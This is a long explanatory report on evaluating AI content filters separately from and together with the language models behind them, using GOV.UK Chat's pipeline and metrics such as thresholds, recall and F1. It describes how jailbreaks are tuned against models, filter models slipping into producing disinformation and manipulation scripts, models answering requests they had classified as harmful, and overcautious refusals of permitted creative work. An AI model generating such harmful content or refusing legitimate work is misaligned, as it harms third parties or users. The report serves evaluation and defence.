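# Evaluating content filters and the language models behind them, separately and together

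## How filters and a language model make up one product

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes answers to requests. Companies that build chatbots and assistants on these models usually add automated filters, which check what the user types and what the model writes and can block either one. The user sees only the final result. Engineers can change the filters and the model separately, and the two may come from different companies.

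In this report, the *underlying model* is the trained language model that writes the answer, including any tendency to refuse that it learned in training, but without external filters. The *moderation layer* is everything outside that model that checks requests or answers and acts on the result. A *filter* is one classifier in the moderation layer, meaning a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". An *input filter* checks the request and an *output filter* checks the answer.

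This section uses GOV.UK Chat as its example because its builders have published their design decisions, including the decision to add an output filter. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services using guidance from the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service (2026), the government team that builds it, released it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. According to the official guidance page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), it runs on the same language model as Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. At least two products therefore use the same model, and GOV.UK Chat adds its own checks.

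### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "How do I apply for a UTR?", a question about a tax reference number. The example comes from *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 description of the system by DSIT, the British science and technology ministry. The first check uses no language model. The software compares the question with a set of patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. An "@" inside an unbroken run of characters counts as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row count as a card number. If any pattern matches, the product rejects the question and tells the user. The UTR question matches none of them, so it passes this check.

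Another input filter checks for jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a model into giving an answer it should not give. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, technical documentation last updated in April 2026, describes this filter as a call to a language model that returns either "pass" or "fail". The product also uses a language model as a router, which sorts each question by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that GOV.UK content can answer) and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists several purposes for the router, including keeping the system from answering harmful or irrelevant queries.

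Next, the software searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for passages close in meaning to the question. It sends the passages to the underlying model along with the question and a *system prompt*, the instructions a developer writes to accompany every request. GOV.UK Chat's system prompt includes an instruction to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The model then writes a draft answer.

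The user sees the draft only if it passes the output filter. The filter is another call to a language model, which compares the draft with numbered rules against such things as personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. A result of "False" means the draft broke no rules. A result of "True" with the numbers "3, 4" means it broke the third and fourth rules.

DSIT lists a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing, answering and checking. "Filter" and "underlying model" are therefore roles, and one trained network can fill both under different instructions. As the filter, it determines whether the user sees the text it wrote as the underlying model.

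The output filter grew out of red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), which records the decision, explains that the tests exposed several problematic scenarios that the team did not believe it could resolve by rewriting the prompt. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have been transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive, and might have exceeded the provider's rate limits. A single call with all the rules in one prompt would be faster and cheaper but harder to inspect, and the complicated prompt might fail. The team also considered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. This promised accuracy but required a large training set and repeated retraining.

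With a live pilot approaching, the team chose to make a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after generating each answer. This approach had shown good accuracy in tests, but the team had done only preliminary work on fine-tuning, so it could not properly compare the two. The team also chose to show blocked users one general message rather than one that named the broken rule.

### The pipeline as a formula

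Without GOV.UK Chat's particulars, the arrangement is a composition of functions:

Filter(Model(Filter(request)))

The innermost part of the formula is the input filter, which receives the request first and either passes it on unchanged or flags it. If it flags the request, the model's answer is not used. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for example, returns a preset message and discards whatever the model produced. The model comes next and receives the request together with the system prompt and any retrieved documents. The outermost part, the output filter, receives the model's draft. In many designs it also receives the request, because an answer such as "about two hours" can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

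A turn can end in several ways:

- The product shows the model's answer.
- The underlying model refuses, and the filters let the refusal through like any other text.
- A filter flags the turn and the product shows a fixed message, a *hard block*.
- The output filter flags the draft, the product generates a replacement, and the filter checks the replacement too. This is a *rewrite*.
- The product hands a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. This is a *fallback*. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* describes one in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which can pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

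Some products change only the flagged part of a text. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking, which replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}. It also describes a "detect" mode, in which the filter records its result and the product takes no action. Detection and action are therefore separate settings, so two products with the same classifier can treat the same flagged answer differently.

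Real systems depart from the formula in ways that affect any score, and one of these is timing. GOV.UK Chat holds back the whole answer until the check is done, and users in its pilots waited 10.7 seconds on average. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) attributes the wait to a preference for accuracy over speed. The team is considering showing answers as the model writes them, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails, because an output filter cannot check a whole answer before it is finished. Microsoft's Azure cloud service can already stream answers this way. According to the company's *Content filtering overview*, Azure sends each segment as the model completes it and stops when a filter flags something, so the user may already have read the beginning of a blocked answer.

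According to the same documentation, if Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the developer's software receives an error notice in the returned data. For that turn, the product is the model alone, Model(request), regardless of how the filter scored in testing.

Agents, which are models that can use external tools such as a search engine or a database, have more points where content can be filtered. Microsoft allows filters on the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. An agent's filter settings completely override those of the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence detection on its input and output, while the agent built on it has violence detection at a different level and none for tools. Only the agent's settings apply, so tool calls and responses are not checked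 for violence.

### Refusals learned in training and blocks by a classifier

Developers have two basic ways to stop a harmful answer. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model alignment, which trains the model to reject unsafe prompts, from content moderation, which uses filters to block unsafe prompts and responses. In everyday usage, people often call both "moderation".

A learned refusal is ordinary model output. Training makes "I can't help with that" a more likely continuation of a request for a poison recipe than the recipe itself. The wording of the refusal varies. It may include an explanation or a safer suggestion, and sometimes it covers only part of the question. The model may also answer the request if someone rephrases it.

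A block, by contrast, happens when a classifier returns a verdict and a few lines of conventional code act on it. Anderson points out in *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4* that developers can easily adjust this part. They can change the cut-off or swap the classifier without retraining the language model or even having access to its internals.

A filter's block and a model's refusal can look the same to the user, because the product's developer writes the block message. An AWS customer can configure one that reads exactly like a model's apology. When classifiers cut off an answer from Anthropic's API, Anthropic supplies no refusal message and leaves the wording to the app's developer.

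Technical labels can also blur the difference between a filter stopping an answer and the model declining to give one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses the label "refusal" for an answer that separate classifiers have stopped, while Anthropic's instructions for building agents present the same label as the simplest way to detect that the model has declined. Microsoft distinguishes the cases more clearly. A flagged prompt produces an error code, and a flagged answer gets the label "content_filter". But these signals go to the developer's software, and users learn of them only if the developer passes them on.

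*Government launches AI chatbot*, a review by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that when a user asks GOV.UK Chat who will win the World Cup, the bot replies that it cannot answer and prompts them to ask something else. The user cannot tell from the wording whether the reply came from the router, a filter, or the underlying model following its system prompt.

### Where the boundary is unclear

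The system prompt is hard to class as part of either the filters or the model. Like a filter, it lies outside the trained model, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. Unlike a filter, it works only by changing what the underlying model writes, so a refusal it causes is still the model's refusal. Two testers may get different results if only one keeps the product's system prompt in place, though both can fairly say they switched the filters off. A test report therefore has to state which prompt was in use. The GOV.UK team treated the prompt and the output filter as separate tools, and used the filter when it judged that the prompt could not do what was needed.

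Classifiers that read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, are harder to categorize. Legilimens, a system built by Wu and colleagues, reads the activations of the "host" model at two tokens (words or fragments of words). Activations at the first token of the answer carry information about the whole request, and those at the last token carry information about both the request and the answer. A small network of one to three layers turns them into a verdict. The host model computes these activations anyway when it writes its answer, so the extra computation stays constant however long the text is.

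Legilimens is trained separately from its host model, gives its own verdict, and does not change the host's answers, so by the definitions above it belongs to the moderation layer. But unlike with an ordinary filter, testing it on any text requires running the host model over that text first, so its score always applies to the two together.

### Harm scores, thresholds and errors

Many filters return a *harm score* rather than a plain yes or no. The score rises with the estimated likelihood or severity of harm, and the developer sets a *threshold* above which the product treats the text as flagged. In an early example, Anderson sent OpenAI's moderation service a question about how to poison someone slowly without their noticing. The service returned a violence score of 0.58 out of 1 and the verdict "flagged: false", so the threshold was evidently higher than 0.58.

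Developers judge such a filter by its errors on examples that people have labelled. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The table uses invented counts for one filter, tested at different thresholds on 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
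|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 125 requests, of which 80 are harmful, so its precision is 64% (80/125). Raising the threshold never increases recall or the false-positive rate, because the filter flags no additional requests, harmful or harmless. Precision usually rises, but not always. The classifier is the same in every row, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without its threshold and false-positive rate.

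Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the same filter at 0.5 still flags 80 of them, but it now flags 495 harmless ones too. Precision drops to 14%, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

Some services use named levels instead of numbers. Microsoft grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and by default it filters medium and above. The names are easy to misread. A threshold of "low" flags the most content, yet a table in Microsoft's documentation labels it "least restrictive". In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer complains that the service blocked a French sentence about whether to address users formally or informally, as "Sexual (medium)". The report is unverified, but if it is accurate, a threshold of "high" would have let the sentence through, along with everything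 the filter had rightly graded medium.

The right threshold for a filter depends on which kind of error does more harm. For its pilot, the Government Digital Service worried most about false positives, which would block legitimate questions and make the service less useful. Because the pilot was closed, it accepted that the filter would miss some inappropriate answers, but that reasoning does not apply to a public launch.

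The team now evaluates both the individual components and the whole system. It uses measures such as precision and recall for classifiers, and factual accuracy and relevance for answers. For the whole product, the Government Digital Service reports that its guardrails prevented all 508 jailbreak attempts it counted in its two pilots. That result proves less if the team relied on its own jailbreak filter to find the attempts, because the count would then leave out any the filter missed.

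A developer can report a score for the filter, the underlying model or the product, and the three scores can support different conclusions about safety. A product may let very little harm through even though its filter misses four in ten harmful requests, because the model refuses most of the requests that the filter misses. If the developer puts the same filter in front of a more compliant model, the product lets more harm through, but the filter's recall on its test set stays the same.

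## Two arguments about what should be scored

One argument for scoring filters separately is that a filter classifies text while the underlying model answers a person, so the two can succeed or fail in different ways. The argument for a single score is that the user receives one reply and usually cannot tell which part of the product produced it.

### A verdict about a text and an answer to a user

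Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to describe the word itself. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give similar examples in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* and trace discussion of the distinction to the logicians Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine. Linguists call language about language *metalanguage*.

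A filter's verdict is a claim about a text, such as "this breaks rule 3". The underlying model usually writes about whatever the user asked about, such as tax or medicine. The filter therefore works at a *meta-level*, and its output needs a different test from the model's. A verdict is correct if it matches the label that the policy assigns to the text, whereas an answer can be judged on whether it is true, relevant and harmless.

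Suppose a user asks why an ethnic slur is offensive. The model's answer quotes the slur, explains its history and criticizes people who use it. The product's policy forbids insulting people with slurs but allows quoting a slur to explain or criticize it, so the correct verdict is "no violation". If the model gets the slur's history wrong, its answer is worse, but the verdict should still be "no violation" because the policy has no rule about historical accuracy. If the filter flags an accurate answer, only the filter has made a mistake. If the company changes its policy to forbid the word in any context, the same flag becomes correct, though the answer is just as accurate.

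Filters do make this mistake. Gligorić and colleagues took hateful statements and false claims from existing datasets, each paired with a reply that repeated part of it to rebut it. One reply traces the charge that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes. When the researchers asked GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hateful statements and missed 20% of the hateful statements themselves. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies based on its toxicity score.

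The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of replies as hateful or false when it answered that question correctly, and 15.8% when it answered incorrectly. Difficult wording could explain both errors, but prompts that taught the difference between use and mention reduced them, which suggests that confusing the two causes at least some of the false flags.

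Commercial services have the same problem. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five moderation services, including OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Amazon's. The services often treated words for groups of people, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They flagged too many replies to hate speech and too many slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed, and they missed hatred in coded language. The researchers tested the services without a chatbot, so no underlying model could have caused these errors.

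A test of a complete chatbot would be harder to interpret. If the user who asked about the slur receives a refusal, the tester knows that the product failed, but not whether the filter flagged a good answer or the model declined to write one. But if the model avoids quoting slurs, an output filter that mishandles quotations will rarely affect the chatbot's users, even if it scores badly when tested alone.

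Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, separate tests of filters from tests of language models on similar grounds, though they do not speak of a meta-level. Their benchmark covers 33 systems, including purpose-built filters and general-purpose language models that the researchers instructed to act as filters. They count JailbreakBench and HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests, as tests of language models. Other researchers sometimes run prompts from such tests through a filter and report its accuracy. But attackers often tune these prompts to get past one model, so Waibl and colleagues argue that the filter's score partly reflects that model.

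The scoring rules differ too. Some jailbreaks work on one model and fail on another. Waibl and colleagues want a filter to flag anything that could be dangerous, so their test gives a filter credit for flagging a jailbreak whether or not it would work. A test of the underlying model counts a jailbreak against the model only if it works. Waibl and colleagues treat factual accuracy similarly. Their set of harmful answers includes advice about overdosing on medicine, and they did not check whether the doses were right, because a filter's job is to recognize harmful content, not verify it. Anyone estimating how dangerous an answer was would need to know whether its doses were right.

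### One network in two roles

GOV.UK Chat uses the same language model to write answers and to check them. If separate scores make sense there, they must be scores for the two uses of the model rather than for separate networks.

OpenAI has published results for the same models as both content filters and chatbots. It made these models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models to read a policy and label text under it. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) recommends them for classification, not chat. But anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and use them in a chatbot, so OpenAI tested them in that role too.

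| Test (scores nearer 100% are better) | Original, 120b | Safeguard, 120b | Original, 20b | Safeguard, 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying: every policy label correct | 32.5% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% |
| Chat: no unsafe answer, self-harm instructions | 91.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 86.0% |
| Chat: no unsafe answer, violent crime | 81.7% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Chat: no unsafe answer, personal data | 88.8% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 90.6% |

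The classification test gives a model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if every label matches. The chat rows come from OpenAI's more difficult set of conversations. The extra training raised the classification score by more than 11 points in both model sizes, but in chat each safeguard model did worse than its original in nine of the eleven categories. OpenAI describes the models as generally on par, with some minor declines, and gives no margins of error. The chat results are therefore better evidence that the training did not help overall than that it did damage. Nobody could have predicted the chat results from the improvement in classification.

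A model built as a filter can also respond as an assistant. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available filter models. Two of them, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Their output included disinformation articles and scripts for manipulating people. Young calls this "helpful mode" and suggests that it comes from the models' earlier training as general assistants. He estimates that it occurred in over a tenth of each model's responses, but the estimate is rough because he used software to pick out long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand.

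In an ordinary pipeline, users never see what the filter writes. The product's code checks the filter's output for a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and if the filter has written an article instead, the code must still pass or block the request. A tester who scores the model as a filter would count the article as a missing verdict. The article is a harmful answer only if it reaches someone, for example because a developer shows the filter's text to users. The kind of failure therefore depends on the role in which the tester scores the text.

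Even without such slips, a model may answer requests that it classifies as harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked general-purpose models to classify requests as harmful or benign by returning a single digit, then checked whether the same models would answer those requests. According to the paper's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to up to 30% of the requests it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large responded to more than half. The paper calls this "metacognitive incoherence".

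These percentages may overstate the problem. The chart's caption describes a broader count that also includes requests a model classified as benign and then refused, so part of each figure could be excessive caution. A response may also be harmless, since a model can answer a dangerous question with safe advice. The researchers ran their main experiments in January and February 2025, on models that the companies have since replaced.

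One network can classify a request as harmful and answer it anyway, which matters more here than the exact rate at which this happens. A good score for recognizing harmful requests therefore does not guarantee a good score for refusing them. Mariaccia and colleagues suggest having models supervise themselves, so that a model's classification can stop an answer it would otherwise have given. In such a product, the same network would be both the filter and the underlying model, but a tester could still score its verdicts and its answers separately.

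If general ability carried over from answering to classifying, developers could skip the separate test and use the most capable model as their filter. The 2025 results suggested that it does carry over, since all six general-purpose models in the main comparison beat all five specialized products on the researchers' overall score. The researchers called this a "bitter lesson", after the observation that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat specialized ones.

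Waibl and colleagues, whose team includes one of the same researchers, got a more mixed result in 2026. The best specialized filters and the best general-purpose models both caught 93–96% of harmful content, but general-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets. Within a model family, greater capability did not predict better detection, though newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms. Developers therefore have to test a model as a filter to find out how well it filters.

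A filter differs from its underlying model in the role it plays. A filter's score applies to a network together with its instructions, the policy it applies and the rule that turns its output into a verdict, so the same weights need a new score when the instructions change. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, is organised on a similar principle. It groups defences by decision rather than by their position in the pipeline, as layered designs do, and specifies what the system has to decide, when it can act on the decision and which part is responsible.

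### What a separate component adds

Physical separation still matters because separate components may make different mistakes. If one network writes an answer and then checks it, the misunderstanding that produced a harmful answer may also lead it to approve that answer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a separate monitoring layer for robots, partly to reduce such shared failures. The layer examines explicit outputs, such as a planned path or a control command, and relies on the monitored system's internal representations only if that system exposes them.

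*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues nearly the opposite for language models. A filter that is given only text lacks the information inside the model, and by the time it checks the answer, an attack on the model has already succeeded. Reading the model's activations, as Legilimens does, recovers some of that information but makes the filter depend on that model.

These papers give conflicting design advice, but their disagreement does not affect what counts as a correct verdict. A detector that reads activations still classifies a request or an answer, so testers can compare its verdict with a policy label. To learn whether the detector tends to fail on the same requests as the model, testers have to run both on the same set of requests.

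The meta-level argument also applies to only part of the moderation layer. It covers the classifier, but a hard block shows the user a message, which can be clear or confusing like any other reply, and a rewrite is itself an answer. The underlying model's output also sometimes includes judgements about texts. A refusal such as "I can't help with that because it could hurt someone" answers the user but also contains a claim about the request, which testers can check against a policy as they would a filter's verdict.

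### The argument from what the user receives

The argument for a single score is that the user sees one reply, cannot see which part of the product produced it, and is helped or harmed by the reply alone. If so, a tester who wants to know how safe or useful the product is should score the reply and can ignore how the product arrived at it.

It can be hard to tell whether a refusal came from a filter or the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle political topics, sorts refusals into error messages, canned messages and text that the model generated. Canned refusals look like the model's own words, but the researchers believe they are fixed messages that replace the model's answer. They had to rely on estimates to separate these from the refusals that the model generated.

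In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) recorded how an earlier generation of users experienced filtering. Starting in August 2023, they ran three-hour workshops with twenty professional comedians at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the tools in groups.

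Several comedians described the tool as a single character with opinions about them. One who writes dark material recalled that it "thought I was going to commit suicide" and stopped producing anything. Another had written a monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. A third said the tool was "uncomfortable" with a monologue about an Asian woman, though it wrote one from the perspective of a white man. One comedian had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist", which may be how the confusion between using and mentioning a word appears to a user.

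None of these accounts shows whether a filter or the model was responsible. The researchers also discuss safety filters and the models' own training together, as moderation. Some participants did think of filters as separate, and one wanted performers to be able to set the filters themselves. Users can evidently know that filters exist without knowing whether one caused a particular refusal. The study was small and its participants already used AI in their work, so it illustrates the experience of dealing with one speaker but does not measure how common it is.

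In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of a reply matters. They gave 480 people questions to ask a chatbot, along with either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. The researchers had prepared replies in advance, ranging from a flat refusal to a complete answer. The type of reply made a large difference to participants' ratings, and the reason for asking made almost none. Replies that gave general information without actionable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals.

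Participants in that study could judge only the text in front of them, so the same refusal would presumably have frustrated them just as much whether a filter or a model had produced it. But the choice of mechanism limits which replies are possible because, unlike a model, a fixed block message cannot give general information about the user's particular question.

The results also show a weakness in the premise that the reply helps or harms the user. Participants preferred complete answers even when the researchers had given them a malicious motive. Someone who wants to track an ex-partner may be satisfied with a reply that explains how, but that reply harms the ex-partner. A single score therefore has to count harm to other people as well. The user can also be worse off in ways that the text of the reply does not show, because checking an answer takes time and the user may give up before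 it appears.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, applies similar reasoning to legal responsibility. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

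Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, or why Moffatt should have known which part was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

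The parallel with filters and models is only partial. Moffatt's dispute involved a chatbot and a web page, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision also has limited legal weight. Business Law Today acknowledges that it did not come from a court, and a legal commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools.

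Air Canada was responsible for its whole website, but the website's parts were still relevant. Moffatt had to show negligence, so the tribunal considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company facing that question might well want to present tests of individual components. The decision supports holding a company responsible for the reply its customer receives, but it does not settle what the company should measure to get that reply right.

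### Objections to a single score

A developer who knows only the share of replies that were harmful or unnecessarily refused does not know what to repair. If a filter flags too many answers that quote slurs, the developer can change its threshold or instructions, but if the model will not discuss slurs at all, the developer has to change the system prompt or train the model further. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it.

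Someone who favours a single score can accept this. The score for the whole product shows whether there is a problem, and scores for the parts help locate it. But outsiders often cannot get scores for the parts. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic use internally, and for that reason called for more research on individual parts of AI systems. Without such access, outsiders can show that a product failed but may have to rely on the company to explain why.

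Another objection is that there is often no single product to score. Developers who connect their own software to a model through an API may get different filters from people who use the same model in the provider's app. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it alone gets no external filters. Even the comedians may not all have used the same combination of model and filters, since ten used ChatGPT-3.5 through an interface that the researchers supplied and the others used their personal accounts. Some filters are available only with a model. Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because Anthropic uses them around its own models and does not offer them separately to other developers.

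Each combination should get its own score. Someone chatting in an app receives the filters and the model together, a company that buys a filter to protect its own model receives only the filter, and someone who downloads open weights receives only the underlying model. The principle of scoring what people receive therefore also supports scoring the filters and the model separately.

A score for a system means little without a list of what the system contained, and evaluators do not always provide one. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, on whether its AI was capable of *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that DeepMind's paper did not include a description of the system under review, which would have shown whether "AI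 model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. According to *AI Safety*, a model with its own guardrails can also become one component of a larger system, which then needs its own assessment.

Some products also reveal that something other than the model has intervened. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) records both first-person refusals from GPT-5, with phrases such as "I can't repeat", and fixed notices, one of which begins "Invalid prompt" and says that access to the content is limited for safety reasons. Such a notice breaks the impression of a single speaker, and the user may realize that the model did not write it.

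For that turn, the premise that users cannot see the source is false, but the case for scoring the reply does not depend on it. A user who knows that a filter blocked a legitimate question still has no answer, and a harmful answer is just as harmful when everyone knows where it came from. Not knowing the source helps explain why the comedians blamed "it" for whatever went wrong, but does not change how useful or dangerous the reply was.

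A notice can still affect what the user does next. A user who learns that an automatic filter stopped a question may reword it or look elsewhere, while one who thinks the model considered the question and refused may give up or decide that the question was improper. The wording of the notice is part of what the user receives, so it should count toward an *end-to-end score*, which testers compute on the final reply, whichever component produced it.

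## How a filter is measured on its own

To test a filter by itself, a tester needs a written policy and a set of texts that people have labelled under it. The tester runs the filter on the texts and counts how often its verdicts match the labels. Most filters can be tested without running the language model behind the filter, because the test set already contains the requests and answers.

### Writing the policy and labelling the texts

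*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes an example of a policy. ("Guardrail model" is a common industry name for a filter.) The policy lists nine kinds of harmful content, including weapons, hate and the exposure of private information. It exempts "benign mentions", meaning sensitive topics raised for purposes such as education, news, fiction or prevention. Under this policy, a filter should flag "How do I build a pipe bomb?" but not "What were the deadliest terrorist attacks in history?"

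Companies draw these lines in different places. Artificial Analysis's policy permits a love scene between consenting adults, while the category list for one NVIDIA filter simply includes "Sexual", along with "Profanity" and "Immoral/Unethical". *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark based on written safety policies, criticizes earlier benchmarks for using ad hoc lists of risks and notes that the same category can have different implications in different fields.

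Requests and answers need separate labels because a harmful request can receive a harmless answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation for another of its filters, gives the example of a user who asks how to steal money and an assistant that refuses. The filter should label the request unsafe and the answer safe.

Labelling is slow, so researchers often have a language model draft the labels. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a benchmark of 4,000 items. A model proposed a category and a severity for each item, annotators checked and corrected the proposals in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The drafts raised the pace from about 25 to 90 items an hour. But people and model agreed on only 69.9% of requests and 63.2% of request–answer pairs, so the corrections were necessary. Even with those corrections,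 the drafts may have biased annotators towards the model's labels in some close cases.

### Running the filter and counting errors

The tester sends every text through the filter and reduces each output to "flagged" or "not flagged". This step can affect the score, because filters use different formats and sometimes return something unreadable. In *gpt-oss-safeguard*, Mozilla.ai documents software that counts an unreadable verdict as a failed check, as if the filter had flagged the text. That rule raises recall when the text is harmful and the false-positive rate when it is harmless.

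Comparing the verdicts with the labels gives four counts: harmful texts flagged, harmful texts missed, harmless texts flagged and harmless texts passed. Recall, the false-positive rate and *specificity* are calculated from these counts. Specificity is the share of harmless texts that the filter passes, so a false-positive rate of 5% means a specificity of 95%.

If the filter returns a score, the tester also has to choose a threshold, preferably on a separate set of labelled texts. Tuning it on the test itself would make the filter look better than it is. Many filters are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" and show no score. Ding and colleagues recover one from the raw numbers, *z*, that the model computes for each of the two words:

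P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Equal numbers give a score of 0.5, and the score rises as the number for "unsafe" increases relative to the other. The method works only if the tester can see those numbers. Mozilla.ai's software returns a verdict but no score for gpt-oss-safeguard, so its users have no threshold to adjust.

Testers also measure delay. Artificial Analysis sent each filter 450 requests after 20 uncounted warm-up requests. Because it sent them one at a time, it did not measure how the filters perform under heavy traffic. It ran almost all the filters on its own graphics processors but had to reach OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so the OpenAI figure may include network time.

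The delay depends partly on whether the filter writes out its reasoning. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a family of AI-agent filters with two modes. One mode, meant for auditors and human reviewers, writes an analysis and then a verdict. The other reads the model's internal state after a single pass over the text and returns a verdict in 45 to 57 milliseconds. A product can often hide an input filter's delay by running the filter alongside the underlying model, but an output filter may delay the answer, as it does in GOV.UK Chat.

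### F1 and what it hides

Most comparisons rank filters by *F1*, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 reaches 100% only if the filter flags every harmful text and nothing else, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of twice the number of correct flags, the number of false flags and the number of misses.

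Different mixtures of errors can give almost the same F1. The invented filter from the first section receives 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 80 harmful requests and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones, for an F1 of 71.1%. At 0.8, it catches 60 harmful requests and wrongly flags 9 harmless ones, for an F1 of 71.0%. The higher threshold doubles the misses and cuts the false flags by four-fifths. A homework helper for children and a tool for novelists would need different thresholds, even though the F1 scores are almost equal.

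F1 also ignores the harmless texts that a filter correctly lets through, so it can move in the opposite direction from *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct. On the WildGuard test set, NVIDIA reports 86% accuracy and an F1 of 0.85 for its filter's verdicts on requests. For verdicts on answers, accuracy is higher (92%) but F1 is lower (0.77). This can happen when few of the answers are harmful, because correct verdicts on the many harmless ones raise accuracy, while even a modest number of errors can lower F1 considerably.

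A filter's F1 can rise while its accuracy falls. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing. They asked Laya whether posts from a social-media dataset were offensive, first without examples and then with five similar, labelled posts as examples. The examples raised its F1 from 57.3% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 43.3%.

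Laya had started to flag far more posts without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. With the examples, its *AUROC* dropped from 0.604 to 0.515. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold, and guessing would give 0.5.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

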